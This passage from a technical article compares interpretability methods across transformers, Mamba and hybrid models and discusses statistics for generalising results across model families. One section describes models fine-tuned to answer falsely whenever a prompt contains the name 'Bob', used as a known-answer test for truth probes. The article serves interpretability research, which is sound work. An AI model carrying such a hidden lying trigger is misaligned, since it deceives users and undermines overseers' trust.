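| Mamba | 2.758 | 52.3% | 2.736 | 53.5% |
| Hybrid, alternating layers | 2.735 | 53.3% | 2.716 | 54.0% |
| Hybrid, side by side | 2.728 | 54.7% | 2.709 | 54.9% |

Mamba has a slightly higher loss than the transformer when both are trained on the same number of tokens, but a lower loss when both are trained with the same compute. Matching tokens is better for studying what an architecture learns from a given text, and matching compute is better for studying what a developer gets from a given budget. Matching model size also affects the comparison, because Bae and colleagues found that for a given budget Mamba does best as a larger model trained on less data.

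In interpretability comparisons, it can be most important to match the models on task performance. Jiang (2026), in *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, trained Pythia and Mamba models with 1.4 billion parameters on a bracket task and probed them for the type of the innermost open bracket. The first comparison used two runs that had reached different accuracies on the task, and the probe was near chance in the Pythia run but scored 0.81 in the Mamba run. This apparent effect of architecture disappeared when Jiang probed each model when it first reached a fixed accuracy, and again at the end of training. All four scores fell between 0.84 and 0.87. Researchers comparing models that are already trained can't return them to a point in training where they performed equally well.

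Matched comparisons exist at larger sizes. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) trains a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2 with 8 billion parameters each. The Mamba models equal or beat the transformer on standard benchmarks but do worse on copying text and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The trained models are public, so other researchers can run white-box methods on them. A sensible plan is to use a set like this to test whether architecture makes a difference, then check the result on other existing models from several lineages.

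### Why every architecture needs every task

The gap between two architectures can depend on the task used to measure it. Bae and colleagues fine-tuned their equal-compute models on several tasks. On SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, Mamba scored 55.6 and the transformer 54.7. On TriviaQA, another question-answering benchmark, Mamba scored 36.5 and the transformer 51.9. A researcher who used only SQuAD would have reported that the architectures were about equal. Researchers can avoid this by running each of several tasks on every architecture.

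Many researchers have treated the layer at which information becomes readable as a property of the architecture. Jiang examined this view by training five kinds of small network (a transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2, and two older recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU) on three tasks, with four random seeds for each combination of network and task. Each network had four layers and learned from sequences of 40 symbols.

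In Parity, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In Dyck, it reads nested brackets and reports how many are open after each one, so "( [ ] (" gives 1, 2, 1, 2. Jiang capped the depth at ten. In S₃, the network reads a series of instructions for rearranging three objects and reports their current order. Jiang fitted a linear probe for the correct answer at each layer. Because the tasks have 2, 11 and 6 possible answers, the scores below are rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

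| Task | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Parity | Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Parity | LSTM | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| S₃ | Transformer | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| S₃ | Mamba | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| S₃ | LSTM | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Dyck | Transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
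| Dyck | Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dyck | LSTM | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On Parity, the answer appears suddenly in the last layer of Mamba and the LSTM, while the transformer builds it up over several layers. On Dyck, the transformer has the answer at once, and the other two build it up. Jiang calls this pattern a reversal. So a researcher can't say that recurrent networks concentrate information late without naming the task.

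The results support that warning better than they support the word "reversal". The largest difference in the table is between tasks, since every network is late on Parity and early on Dyck. The transformer is ahead of Mamba on both, so the shape of the build-up changes but not which network gets there first. The transformer's average on Parity also hides a lot of variation across the four seeds, whose unrounded scores at the third layer ran from 0.266 to 0.951. On S₃, the transformer and Mamba rise at much the same pace.

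Jiang included S₃ to test whether Parity behaved as it did because the order of its symbols doesn't affect the final answer. Order does affect the answer in S₃, but S₃ still behaved like Parity. Jiang first concluded that the kind of computation matters, because Parity and S₃ need only a running update, while Dyck needs a stack, a memory of which brackets are still open. This explanation was always doubtful, since nesting depth is also a running count, which rises by one at each opening bracket and falls by one at each closing bracket. In a later version of the paper, Jiang used the explanation to predict results on three new tasks before training any models. None of the predictions held in both the transformer and Mamba, and Jiang withdrew the explanation.

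The descriptive pattern carried over to larger, pretrained models. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, again with four seeds. On Parity, the answer became readable late in Mamba and gradually in Pythia. On Dyck, it was readable within Pythia's first few layers and emerged more slowly in Mamba. Jiang also tested bracket depth in real Python code. Pythia came within a point of its best score 55% of the way through its layers, and Mamba did so 83% of the way through.

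In a second check on the pretrained models, a measurement error looked like an architectural difference. Jiang removed the probe's direction ŵ from the activations by replacing h with h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, and measured how much accuracy fell. In the first version of the paper, Pythia's accuracy on Dyck fell by about 81 points at a middle layer, while Mamba's never fell by more than 5 on average at any layer. It looked as if Mamba spread its information too widely for any one direction to matter. In the later version, Jiang traces this result to having removed the direction from a different set of activations than the one used to fit the probe. With that corrected, Mamba loses 46% of its accuracy above chance at its most sensitive layer and Pythia loses 30%, though both figures vary widely between seeds. In both models, the most sensitive layer comes before the one where the probe is most accurate.

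Other results depended less on the task. When Jiang tested the small networks on sequences three times as long as the training sequences, the order was the same every time.

| Network | Parity | S₃ | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.6% |
| Mamba | 77.3% | 48.2% | 52.4% |
| Transformer | 66.6% | 42.1% | 37.4% |

By contrast, removing Mamba's short convolution, a component that mixes neighbouring tokens, lowered scores by 12.6 points on S₃ and 6.8 on Parity but had no significant effect on Dyck. Without the crossed design, it would have been impossible to tell which of these findings were due to the architecture and which to the task.

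The largest model in the study's main fine-tuning experiments has 410 million parameters, and Jiang tested it only on Dyck. The Dyck pattern appeared again in frozen models with 1.4 billion parameters, but Parity and S₃ were barely readable, so Jiang couldn't make half of the comparison. The evidence on hybrids is also limited. In small hybrids, the type of the top layer seemed to determine how readable the third layer was. This result held with new seeds but not in six-layer versions.

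### What a run of successes is worth

Suppose a method succeeds in all k model families a researcher tries. If its true success rate across families is p, the chance of this result is pᵏ. The lowest success rate still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%, so p = 0.05^(1/k).

| Families tried, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
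| 9 | 72% |
| 29 | 90% |

A method that has worked in all three families tested might still fail in most families. A single failure also makes a large difference. If the method works in eight of nine families instead of all nine, the lower bound on the share of families where it works drops from 72% to 57%.

Even these modest figures rest on generous assumptions. The families must be independent. The researcher must define success beforehand, report every family she tried, and not stop testing because the results so far are favorable. Most importantly, the families must be a random sample from the population in the claim, and released models aren't a random sample of any population. Companies release the models that turned out well, and researchers pick popular ones that work with their hardware and software. The bound then describes a hypothetical population of families that could have been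 released and chosen in the same way.

The bound also applies only to the class of models the researcher sampled. To get a 90% bound for each of the three classes in the truth-probe claim, she would need 29 independent families per class, or 87 in total. There may not be 29 state-space lineages. But if a class is small enough, she can test every lineage that fits her definition and report the results without inferring anything about untested ones, though her claim then covers only the models that exist now.

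### Correcting for related models

Most studies include several models from the same family. A correction from survey sampling estimates how many independent models they are worth. For n models in families of equal size m, it is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If ρ is 0, results from models in the same family are no more alike than results from models in different families, and if it is 1, models in the same family always give the same result. Suppose a method works on 70% of models overall and ρ is 0.6. If it works on one model in a family, the chance that it works on another is 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 88%.

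Twelve models in four families of three, with ρ = 0.6, count as about 5.5 independent models (12/2.2). If the method works on all twelve, the lower bound is around 58%, rather than the 78% that twelve independent models would give. Putting an effective number into the earlier formula is only a rule of thumb. Adding models from the same families helps very little, since even a hundred models in each of the four would raise the effective number to only 6.6. A researcher with time to test one more model should therefore nearly always choose one from a new family.

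The difficulty is finding ρ. If every model succeeds, the results contain no variation from which to estimate it, and the researcher has to borrow a value from earlier work or show how the answer changes across a range of values. Continuous scores such as accuracy carry more information, and a hierarchical model can use them. It treats each score as a sum,

score = overall average + family effect + model effect,

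and estimates how much the family effects vary and how much the models vary within families. The correlation ρ is the family variance divided by the total of the two. Take some invented results for the truth probe.

| Family | Class | Accuracy of its three models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transformer | 0.91, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | Transformer | 0.88, 0.86, 0.90 | 0.88 |
| C | Hybrid | 0.87, 0.85, 0.83 | 0.85 |
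| D | State-space | 0.62, 0.58, 0.57 | 0.59 |

The overall average accuracy is 0.805. If the researcher treats the twelve models as independent, the 95% interval around it runs from 0.72 to 0.89. But nearly all of the variation is between families, so ρ is about 0.98 and the effective number of models is about four. An interval based on the four family averages runs from 0.57 to 1.04. It extends past 1, the highest possible accuracy, which also shows how imprecise an estimate from four families is. A prediction for a fifth family would be even less certain.

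Linguistic typologists, who compare the world's languages to find features that tend to occur together, have long dealt with the same problem. *Computational Typology* (Jäger, 2026) gives an example from 422 languages. Among those that build words mainly with prefixes, 92% put words like "in" before the noun, compared with 21% of those that mainly use suffixes. This difference may come from shared history rather than a law of language, because related languages may have inherited both features from a common ancestor and neighbouring languages may have borrowed them from each other. Linguists and anthropologists call this Galton's problem.

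Jäger analyses the data as if every language were independent, then with two methods that allow for shared ancestry, and reports very different results. One way to allow for shared ancestry is to give each language family its own effect, as in the equation above. Another is to use a family tree and expect languages that split more recently to be more alike. For neural networks, the tests of weight ancestry could supply such a tree, although merged models have more than one parent. A tree of inherited weights would also miss distillation, which is more like borrowing between neighbouring languages.

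Jäger's other example is a reported link between how many speakers a language has and how many distinct sounds it uses. The correlation looks very strong across all the languages together, but it is weak within individual regions and reversed in some. A study of neural networks could easily go wrong in the same way. If a probe happens to work well on one vendor's large models and poorly on another vendor's small ones, its accuracy will appear to rise with size even if it doesn't within either vendor's range.

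Comparisons between pairs of models need a further correction. In Kim and colleagues' regression on shared errors, each of the 349 models appears in 348 pairs, so one unusual model affects 348 observations. A researcher can include an effect for each model in every pair that contains it, or resample whole models instead of pairs, as a transfer study in a later section does. Either way, the uncertainty estimate reflects at most 349 independent models, and fewer if many of them are related.

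### Why to report each family, and when one failure is enough

In the invented results, the overall average is 0.805, just above the 0.80 threshold that the researcher set for each class in the truth-probe claim. The median state-space model scores 0.58, so the claim fails, but anyone who saw only the average would think it had passed. The average also depends on which models are in the sample. Adding three more transformers that score 0.90 would raise it to 0.824 without changing how well the probe works on state-space models. A table of results by family avoids both problems and lets readers weight the families to match the population they care about.

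One sound counterexample refutes the claim that a method works on every architecture, but not the claim that it usually works. Linguists draw a similar distinction between absolute universals, which hold in every language, and statistical universals, which hold in most.

Even for claims of the second kind, some tests are far more informative than others. Suppose a researcher considers two hypotheses equally likely, that her method works in any class of model and that it depends on attention. Both predict success on another dense transformer, so ten more successes there wouldn't help her choose between them. But if the chance of success on Mamba is 90% under the first hypothesis and 10% under the second, a single failure on Mamba would make the second nine times as likely as the first, and a single success would do the reverse.

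Jiang's explanation had seemed to fit three tasks and five kinds of network, but other tasks contradicted it. One was addition with carrying, which the explanation classed with Parity. Jiang predicted a score below 0.50, on a scale where high means that the answer is readable from the early layers. The transformer scored 0.94 and Mamba nearly 1.00. Jiang found that this was probably because the current column of digits reveals most of the answer. Training more networks on Parity would not have shown the explanation's failure.

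A counterexample needs as much checking as a success. Jiang's first results on pretrained Mamba looked like a failure of the ablation method on a new architecture, but those results were wrong. Before counting a failure as evidence against a method, a researcher should confirm that the model can do the task, that she is measuring the same quantity as in the original model, and that the failure recurs with another seed or a related model. She should write these checks down before running the test so that she isn't tempted to apply them only to results she doesn't like.

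## Adapting a white-box method to a different architecture

Jiang's first ablation of Mamba ran without errors and gave plausible numbers, but it used the wrong activations. White-box methods are prone to this kind of mistake because they rely on specific parts of a network, and another architecture may lack those parts or have similar ones that work differently. A researcher can catch most of these mistakes by working in a fixed order.

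1. List every part of the network that the method assumes, such as a residual stream, attention weights or a separate MLP.
2. Find the counterpart of each part in the new architecture, or establish that there is none.
3. Change the method to use the counterparts, and write down every approximation.
4. Check that the changed method reproduces the model's own computation. If it splits an output into contributions from each token, for example, the contributions should add up to the output.
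5. Run it on a case with a known answer, and against a random control, such as a random direction of the same length.
6. Only then use it on questions whose answers are unknown.

Reproducing the model's computation exposes errors in algebra and code, while testing the method on a case with a known answer shows whether a correct calculation measures what the researcher wants.

How much work this takes depends on the method.

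| Method | What it assumes | Counterpart elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, probes, lenses | A residual stream | Mamba and RWKV have one |
| Attention maps, attention knockout | A weight for each pair of tokens | Mamba has none, but its state update implies one |
| Relevance propagation | A rule for passing relevance back through every operation | Mamba's state update and gates need new rules |
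| Transcoders | An MLP separate from attention | Mamba has no separate MLP |
| Activation patching | The same components run before and after the patch | In a mixture of experts, the patch can change which ones run |

### Methods that use the residual stream

Steering, probes and lenses need the least adaptation, and Paulo and colleagues applied all three to recurrent networks with almost no changes. For steering, they used pairs of multiple-choice prompts, one ending with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They averaged the difference in activations at the answer letter across the pairs, multiplied it by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and added the result to the residual stream.

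The closest comparison was between Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same text collection and fine-tuned on the same chat data. Across seven behaviours, steering changed the probability of the behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. It hardly changed sycophancy in either model.

These figures are maxima, because Paulo and colleagues report the layer with the largest effect for each behaviour and multiplier. Picking the best layer inflates a steering result, as it does a probe's score, and inflates it more in a deeper model. If steering did nothing and the measured change at each layer were independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the largest change would still be about 0.06 on average in a model with 32 layers and about 0.07 in one with 64. Mamba-2.8B has 64 layers, roughly twice as many as a typical transformer of its size. A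 researcher can remove the bias by choosing the layer on half of the prompts and reporting the effect on the other half. They can also run the same search with random vectors to measure how much of the effect any vector could produce.

Recurrent networks can also be steered through their fixed-size state. Paulo and colleagues computed the same kind of difference on the state and added it there, which worked in both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of the two separate effects, perhaps because changes to the residual stream already alter the state. State steering is an extension made for recurrent networks, so its success isn't evidence that the original method transfers.

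The logit lens reads a provisional prediction from a middle layer by applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix to that layer's residual stream vector, h. The tuned lens first applies a correction fitted for that layer, replacing h with Ah + b. Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses on three sizes of Mamba and on RWKV. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth.

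In Mamba's early layers, though, both lenses mostly returned the input token. This is probably because these Mamba models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into tokens, so decoding an early layer gives back the input token. The Pythia and RWKV models used for comparison have two separate matrices. This design choice is unrelated to recurrence, and two transformers might also differ on it, so the list of assumptions has to include such details.

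To test probes where the correct answer is known, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained the name "Bob" and truthfully when it contained "Alice". They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions where the true and false answers differ. An AUROC of 1 means the probe's ranking matches the truth, and 0 means it matches the model's false output. A difference-in-means probe, built much like the truth probe, averaged 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM over eleven tasks.

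The transformer's reported average of 0.52 on one of the other probes, against 0.76 for Mamba, is probably a copying error. Its scores on the eleven tasks, listed in the paper's appendix, average 0.71, and 0.52 matches its score on the last task alone. Results varied far more between tasks than between architectures. In Mamba, the difference-in-means probe scored 0.98 on sentiment and 0.49 on modular arithmetic. The low arithmetic score is little evidence about the probe, because the model itself scored only 0.59 on hard arithmetic questions in the truthful setting.

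### Deriving an attention matrix for Mamba

Methods based on attention weights need more work because Mamba has none to read. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived a substitute from the state update. A Mamba layer processes many channels, each with its own small state h. For one channel, with input x and output y, the update at token t is

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, and yₜ = Cₜhₜ.

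A sets how much of the old state survives, B how strongly the new input enters, and C how the output reads the state. The model computes all three from the text at each token. Starting from an empty state, the three tokens "Lyon is in" give

h₁ = B₁x₁

h₂ = A₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂

h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃.

Multiplying the last line by C₃ gives the output at "in" as a weighted sum of the inputs:

y₃ = (C₃A₃A₂B₁)x₁ + (C₃A₃B₂)x₂ + (C₃B₃)x₃.

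The three brackets are the weights that "in" gives to "Lyon", "is" and itself. In general, token i gives an earlier token j the weight

αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ(AᵢAᵢ₋₁…Aⱼ₊₁)Bⱼ.

As an example, let the state be a single number, with A₂ = 0.9 and A₃ = 0.8. Let B be 1, 0.1 and 0.5 at the three tokens, and C be 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Output at | Weight on "Lyon" | Weight on "is" | Weight on "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
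| "is" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "in" | 1.44 | 0.16 | 1 |

We can check the matrix against the recurrence. If the inputs are 2, 1 and −1, the states are 2, 1.9 and 1.02, and the final output is 2 × 1.02 = 2.04. The last row of the matrix gives 1.44 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 + 1 × (−1), which is also 2.04.

This check is worth running because the indices are easy to get wrong. Two later works that use the derivation, discussed below, print the product with an extra factor, starting at Aⱼ instead of Aⱼ₊₁. If A₁ were 0.5, the longer product would give 0.784 for the final output. The error may be only in the write-ups, but a comparison on three tokens would show whether it is also in the code.

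Unlike ordinary attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 for each token, the implied weights in the matrix can be negative and have no fixed sum. Each channel also has its own matrix, so there are many more matrices than in ordinary attention. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision Mamba with 384 channels per layer to a similar transformer with 3 attention heads. They average over channels to get one map per layer, but weights of 0.8 in one channel and −0.8 in another average to zero, even though the token matters in both.

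Most importantly, the matrix covers only the state update. It leaves out the short convolution that mixes each token with its neighbours before that step, and the gate that scales every channel afterwards. The weights also apply to only one text. Replacing "Lyon" with "Paris" changes A, B and C as well as x, so the original matrix can't be used to predict the effect.

Newer versions of Mamba need a new derivation. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) describes Mamba-1 as having a separate decay for each coordinate of the state, and Mamba-2 as having one for each head, a group of channels. Mamba-3 adds a rotation and a "two-endpoint write". If this means that each update writes both the current and previous inputs, then every token enters the state twice and its weight is a sum of two terms, one of which code written for Mamba-1 would miss.

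### Cutting connections between tokens

Attention knockout tests whether a model needs the information that passes between two tokens. The experimenter sets the attention weight between them to zero and measures how much the probability of the right answer falls. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to the implied matrix. In the example above, cutting "in" off from "Lyon" removes 2.88 from the output and leaves −0.84.

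Editing the state directly cannot block the connection between a single pair of tokens. Once "Lyon" has entered the state, it affects every later token, so removing it there would also change the output at "is". Sharma, Atkinson and Bau had earlier accepted this limit and blocked a token from all later ones. Working from the matrix lets the experimenter block a single pair, as in a transformer, which makes the two sets of results easier to compare.

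Endy and colleagues used 672 facts that all their main models completed correctly, such as the owner of Beats Music. They cut connections to the last token in nine consecutive layers at a time, in Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2, with further tests on Llama 3 and Mistral. In every model, cutting off the subject of the sentence in the later middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer. Other effects differed. GPT-2 relied on the words for the relation ("is owned by") in its early layers and the Mamba models in their late ones. GPT-2 also depended on the first token of the text, which the Mamba models did not. (A later section asks what it takes to show that two models use the same mechanism.)

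In Mamba, cutting connections in the matrix may not block all information flow between tokens, because the convolution still mixes nearby tokens, usually over a span of four. In "Beats Music is owned by", if each word is one token, the convolution at "by" takes in "Music" directly, even if the matrix connection between them is cut. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain the role of the convolution, but they group it with operations that don't move information between tokens, although it does so over a short range. A follow-up could put at least four tokens between the subject and the end of the prompt, or cut the convolution's connections too.

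The number of layers also matters, because nine layers are 37.5% of the smallest Mamba but only 14% of a 64-layer one. The cuts did much more damage to the small models. When Endy and colleagues used narrower windows, the small models' results looked more like those of the larger models. Cutting the same fraction of layers in every model would be a fairer default.

When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's connection to itself in Mamba-1's final nine layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. This result has no explanation yet, and removing information should rarely raise the probability of a right answer that much. The connection may normally suppress the right answer, the cut may push the activations into a range that never occurs in normal use, or there may be a bug. Cutting the same number of randomly chosen connections would help distinguish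 these explanations. So would repeating the cut on facts the model hasn't learned, where a rise to nearly 1 could hardly come from recall.

### Passing relevance back through the recurrence

Layer-wise relevance propagation explains an output by dividing its score among the inputs of the last layer, then among the inputs of the layer before, and so on back to the tokens. Under a requirement called conservation, the total must stay the same at each step, so that the tokens' scores add up to the output score.

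The simplest version of layer-wise relevance propagation multiplies each input by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. This conserves relevance when the output is proportional to the input, but Mamba has three operations where it isn't. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) derives the error at each operation and a rule to remove it.

Gradient times input can overstate the output of some components. The activation function SiLU multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that itself depends on x. At x = 2 the output is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18. Treating the multiplier as a constant corrects this to 1.76. The gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so doubling the input quadruples the output, and gradient times input gives exactly twice the true value. A rule that halves the result corrects this.

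The state update fails because A, B and C depend on the text. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat them as constants too, which gives the same weights as the implied matrix. In the three-token example, the relevance to the final output is 2.88 for "Lyon", 0.16 for "is" and −1 for "in", which add up to 2.04.

The change takes only a few lines of code, since most software can treat a quantity as constant when it computes gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked conservation on a 130-million-parameter Mamba that classified film reviews and on an image model. Plain gradient times input violated conservation severely. With the new rules, the token scores summed to nearly the model's output, and the remaining gap came from some layers' constant terms, which belong to no token.

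Conservation is a necessary check but a weak one, since a method that gave all the relevance to the first token would also pass. Because the rules hold A, B and C constant, they leave out a token's effect on what the state keeps. If the word "not" works mainly by making the model discard what came before, this method will tend to understate its importance. Transformer relevance methods that hold attention weights constant have the same limitation, so a comparison between the architectures is at least fair in that respect.

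### Testing the substitutes against a known answer

In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) ran several of these methods on the same test. Their own method starts from the implied matrix and follows each token's contribution through the convolution, the gate and the output matrix, which produces a vector in the residual stream. The length of that vector is the score for a pair of tokens. Because the method never averages the channels, positive and negative weights can't cancel in the way described above.

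SiLU is again the obstacle, because the convolution adds several tokens together before SiLU acts on the sum, and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. For instance, SiLU(2) is 1.76, while SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso still apply SiLU to each part separately, because this gave the smallest error of the approximations they tried. In a 48-layer Mamba-2, their error measure rises from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third, so the method is least exact near the output.

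The test with a known answer uses small Mamba models trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens. When the model writes the tenth token of the copy, it must get its information from around the tenth token of the original, so a good map should show a diagonal line. The table shows how well each method recovers that line, measured by AUC (the AUROC used earlier) and by average precision, which is stricter when few pairs are correct, as here.

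| Method | Mamba-1, AUC | Mamba-1, precision | Mamba-2, AUC | Mamba-2, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied attention | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | not available | not available |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, a second scoring rule | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

LaTIM does best, and the implied matrix alone recovers only part of the pattern. Each version of Mamba needs its own test, because LaTIM is nearly perfect on Mamba-2 but only modestly better than the implied matrix on Mamba-1.

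A second test, on translation, gives a different ranking. Pitorro and Treviso compared each method's map with reference alignments between German and English words. On the smaller Mamba-1, the error was 0.46 for LaTIM, 0.50 for MambaLRP and 0.84 for implied attention. But LaTIM and implied attention were each scored at their best layer, while MambaLRP combined all the layers. The version of LaTIM that also combines layers had an error of 0.68. So MambaLRP, the worst method on copying, was the best of those scored without choosing a layer. Choosing LaTIM's layer on separate sentences would have shown how much of its lead came from that choice.

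Pitorro and Treviso also offer an exact version. They removed SiLU from the relevant part of Mamba-2 and continued training it, which brought the error to zero. Translation quality stayed about the same (83.3, against 83.6 for a model that kept SiLU and had the same extra training). This is useful for building a more interpretable Mamba, but it isn't an exact explanation of the original model, because the modified model is a different network.

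### When the new architecture has no counterpart

A transcoder is a network trained to imitate one part of a model using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a transformer, it usually replaces an MLP. The MLP processes each token separately, so the transcoder needs only one token's vector as input. Mamba combines the roles of attention and the MLP in a single block, so it has no separate MLP to replace.

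A 2026 blog post, *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, replaces the whole block instead. In a four-layer Mamba trained on simple children's stories, the post describes a feature that was active at the end of "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so" but not after "I'm so" alone. Switching it on after the short prompt changed the model's top prediction from "excited" to "hungry". The author used the implied matrix to trace the feature back to the word "eat" through one channel of the first layer.

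The intervention is good evidence that the feature affects the output, but much weaker evidence that the transcoders reproduce the model. In the post's formulas, each transcoder takes only the current token's vector as input, while the block's output also depends on earlier tokens through the state. In the first layer that vector is the token's embedding, so the transcoder must give the same output for "so" in every sentence, whereas the real block's output varies with context. The post includes no figures for how closely the transcoders match the blocks, and no control with randomly chosen features. Its tracing also treats the convolution as a rescaling of each token, which attributes information from neighbouring tokens to the token itself.

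An adapted method may no longer be the same method. A transcoder for an MLP explains computation on one token, while a transcoder for a Mamba block must also explain how information moves between tokens. One useful test is to apply the adapted version to the original architecture and check whether it gives the original results. For example, a researcher could train a transcoder on a whole transformer layer, including attention, and compare its features with those from the MLP alone. If they differ, the Mamba result comes from a new method that needs its own validation, and it doesn't add to the evidence for the original.

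Some methods are deliberately designed for the new architecture rather than adapted to it. Endy and colleagues sorted Mamba's channels by how slowly they forget and cut only some of them. Cutting the third that forgot most slowly affected recall nearly as much as cutting all the channels, while cutting the third that forgot fastest had little effect. Transformers have no decay rate to sort by, so this is a claim about Mamba only.

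### Mixture of experts and hybrids

In a mixture-of-experts model, whether a patch reroutes a token depends on how close the router's scores are. Suppose the router picks the two highest-scoring experts from scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.2. A patch that raises the third score by 0.05 leaves the choice unchanged, but one that raises it by 0.15 replaces the second expert with the third, so a different set of weights processes the token.

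In a mixture-of-experts model, the experimenter can separate a patch's direct effect from the effect of rerouting by running the patch twice. The router chooses freely in the first run, and in the second the experimenter forces every later layer to use the same experts, in the same proportions, as before the patch. If the free run lowers the log-probability of the answer by 1.2 and the fixed run lowers it by 0.5, the change of experts accounts for the other 0.7. The fixed run is the fairer comparison with a dense model, which has no routing to change, while the free run shows what would happen in use. Gradient methods need particular care because a gradient describes very small changes and doesn't show whether a slightly larger one would bring in another expert.

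In a mixture-of-experts model, the effect of a steering vector may grow smoothly with its strength and then jump when the router selects different experts, so a strength chosen on one set of prompts may have a different effect on another. Recording the selected experts at each strength would show whether the routing changed.

In hybrid models, the attention layers' weights sum to 1 but the Mamba layers' implied weights don't, so putting both on one map or multiplying them across layers would give the Mamba layers an arbitrary importance. Measuring contributions as vectors in the residual stream, as LaTIM does, expresses them in the same units for both kinds of layer. Pitorro and Treviso tested LaTIM only on pure Mamba models and expect that hybrids might need further changes to the method.

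### How widely the Mamba steering gains were tested

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make the broadest recent claim in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They look for a layer where information seems to pass through a narrow channel, then multiply selected activations there by 5 or 2. They report an average gain of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, without task-specific tuning. In their conference slides, they go further and state that steering "transfers across architectures".

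The seven models include two of the paper's own variants of Mamba, one of them already steered. The other five are Mamba-130M, another Mamba of the same size, Mamba-2, DenseMamba and Hyena. None is a transformer or a hybrid, and GPT-2 appears only as an unsteered comparison. Hyena differs most from Mamba because it uses long convolutions instead of a recurrent state. The method selects activations that respond strongly to Δ, the quantity that sets Mamba's step size. Hyena has no Δ, so steering it requires another criterion for selecting activations. The claim in the paper is more cautious than the one in the slides, and the paper lists generalisation to other architectures as an open question.

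The authors look for the layer again in each model, so only the search procedure transfers. In the slides, the layer is 20 of 24 in the smallest Mamba and 53 of 64 in the largest, and it falls between 83% and 90% of the way through in all five sizes. That regularity is interesting, and picking the layer by an internal measure is better than by benchmark score. They also tune once per model, on general text. But a comparison between a tuned method and an untuned model should also include a random choice of activations given the same tuning.

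The controls for Mamba-130M don't show a gain. On an instruction-following benchmark, steering the chosen activations in the chosen layer leaves accuracy at 72.5%, while steering random activations lowers it to 67.0% and steering the neighbouring layers lowers it to between 59% and 69%. Elsewhere in the paper, Mohan and colleagues report that their largest gain was 17.5%, for Mamba on the same benchmark, and that their average gain was 23.32%. An average can't exceed the largest value, so the two figures must be in different units or one of them is wrong.

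The tuning results are also close to noise. From a baseline of 47.0%, multiplying the selected activations by 1.5 gave 43.0%, by 2 gave 47.4%, by 3 gave 46.0%, and by 5 gave 48.5%, the best result. There is no obvious reason why 1.5 should hurt while 2 helps, so the best factor might well be different on new text. In a separate test, setting the selected activations to zero raised accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%, a much larger gain than amplifying them ever gave. This makes it hard to argue that amplification relieves a bottleneck.

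It is unclear which activations the method changes. Mohan and colleagues describe the target as the layer's recurrent state, but elsewhere place it in the component that computes Δ. They number the candidate activations from 0 to 767, and the residual stream in Mamba-130M is 768 wide. The recurrent part of the layer is twice as wide, with 1,536 channels, and each channel's state holds 16 numbers. A hook on the block's input or output would therefore fit the count better than a hook on the state. If the hook is on the input or output, the method is a form of residual-stream steering, which might make it easier to test on transformers.

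### What the software reads

Libraries make this kind of confusion more or less likely. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, began by rewriting each supported transformer in its own code, with the same names for the same parts in every model. A script that reads the attention weights of layer 5 can then run on GPT-2 and Llama unchanged. The shared names are a list of assumed parts, which is the first step of the procedure, and they suit models built from attention and MLPs. A Mamba layer has different parts, so someone has to choose new names and decide what each one refers to.

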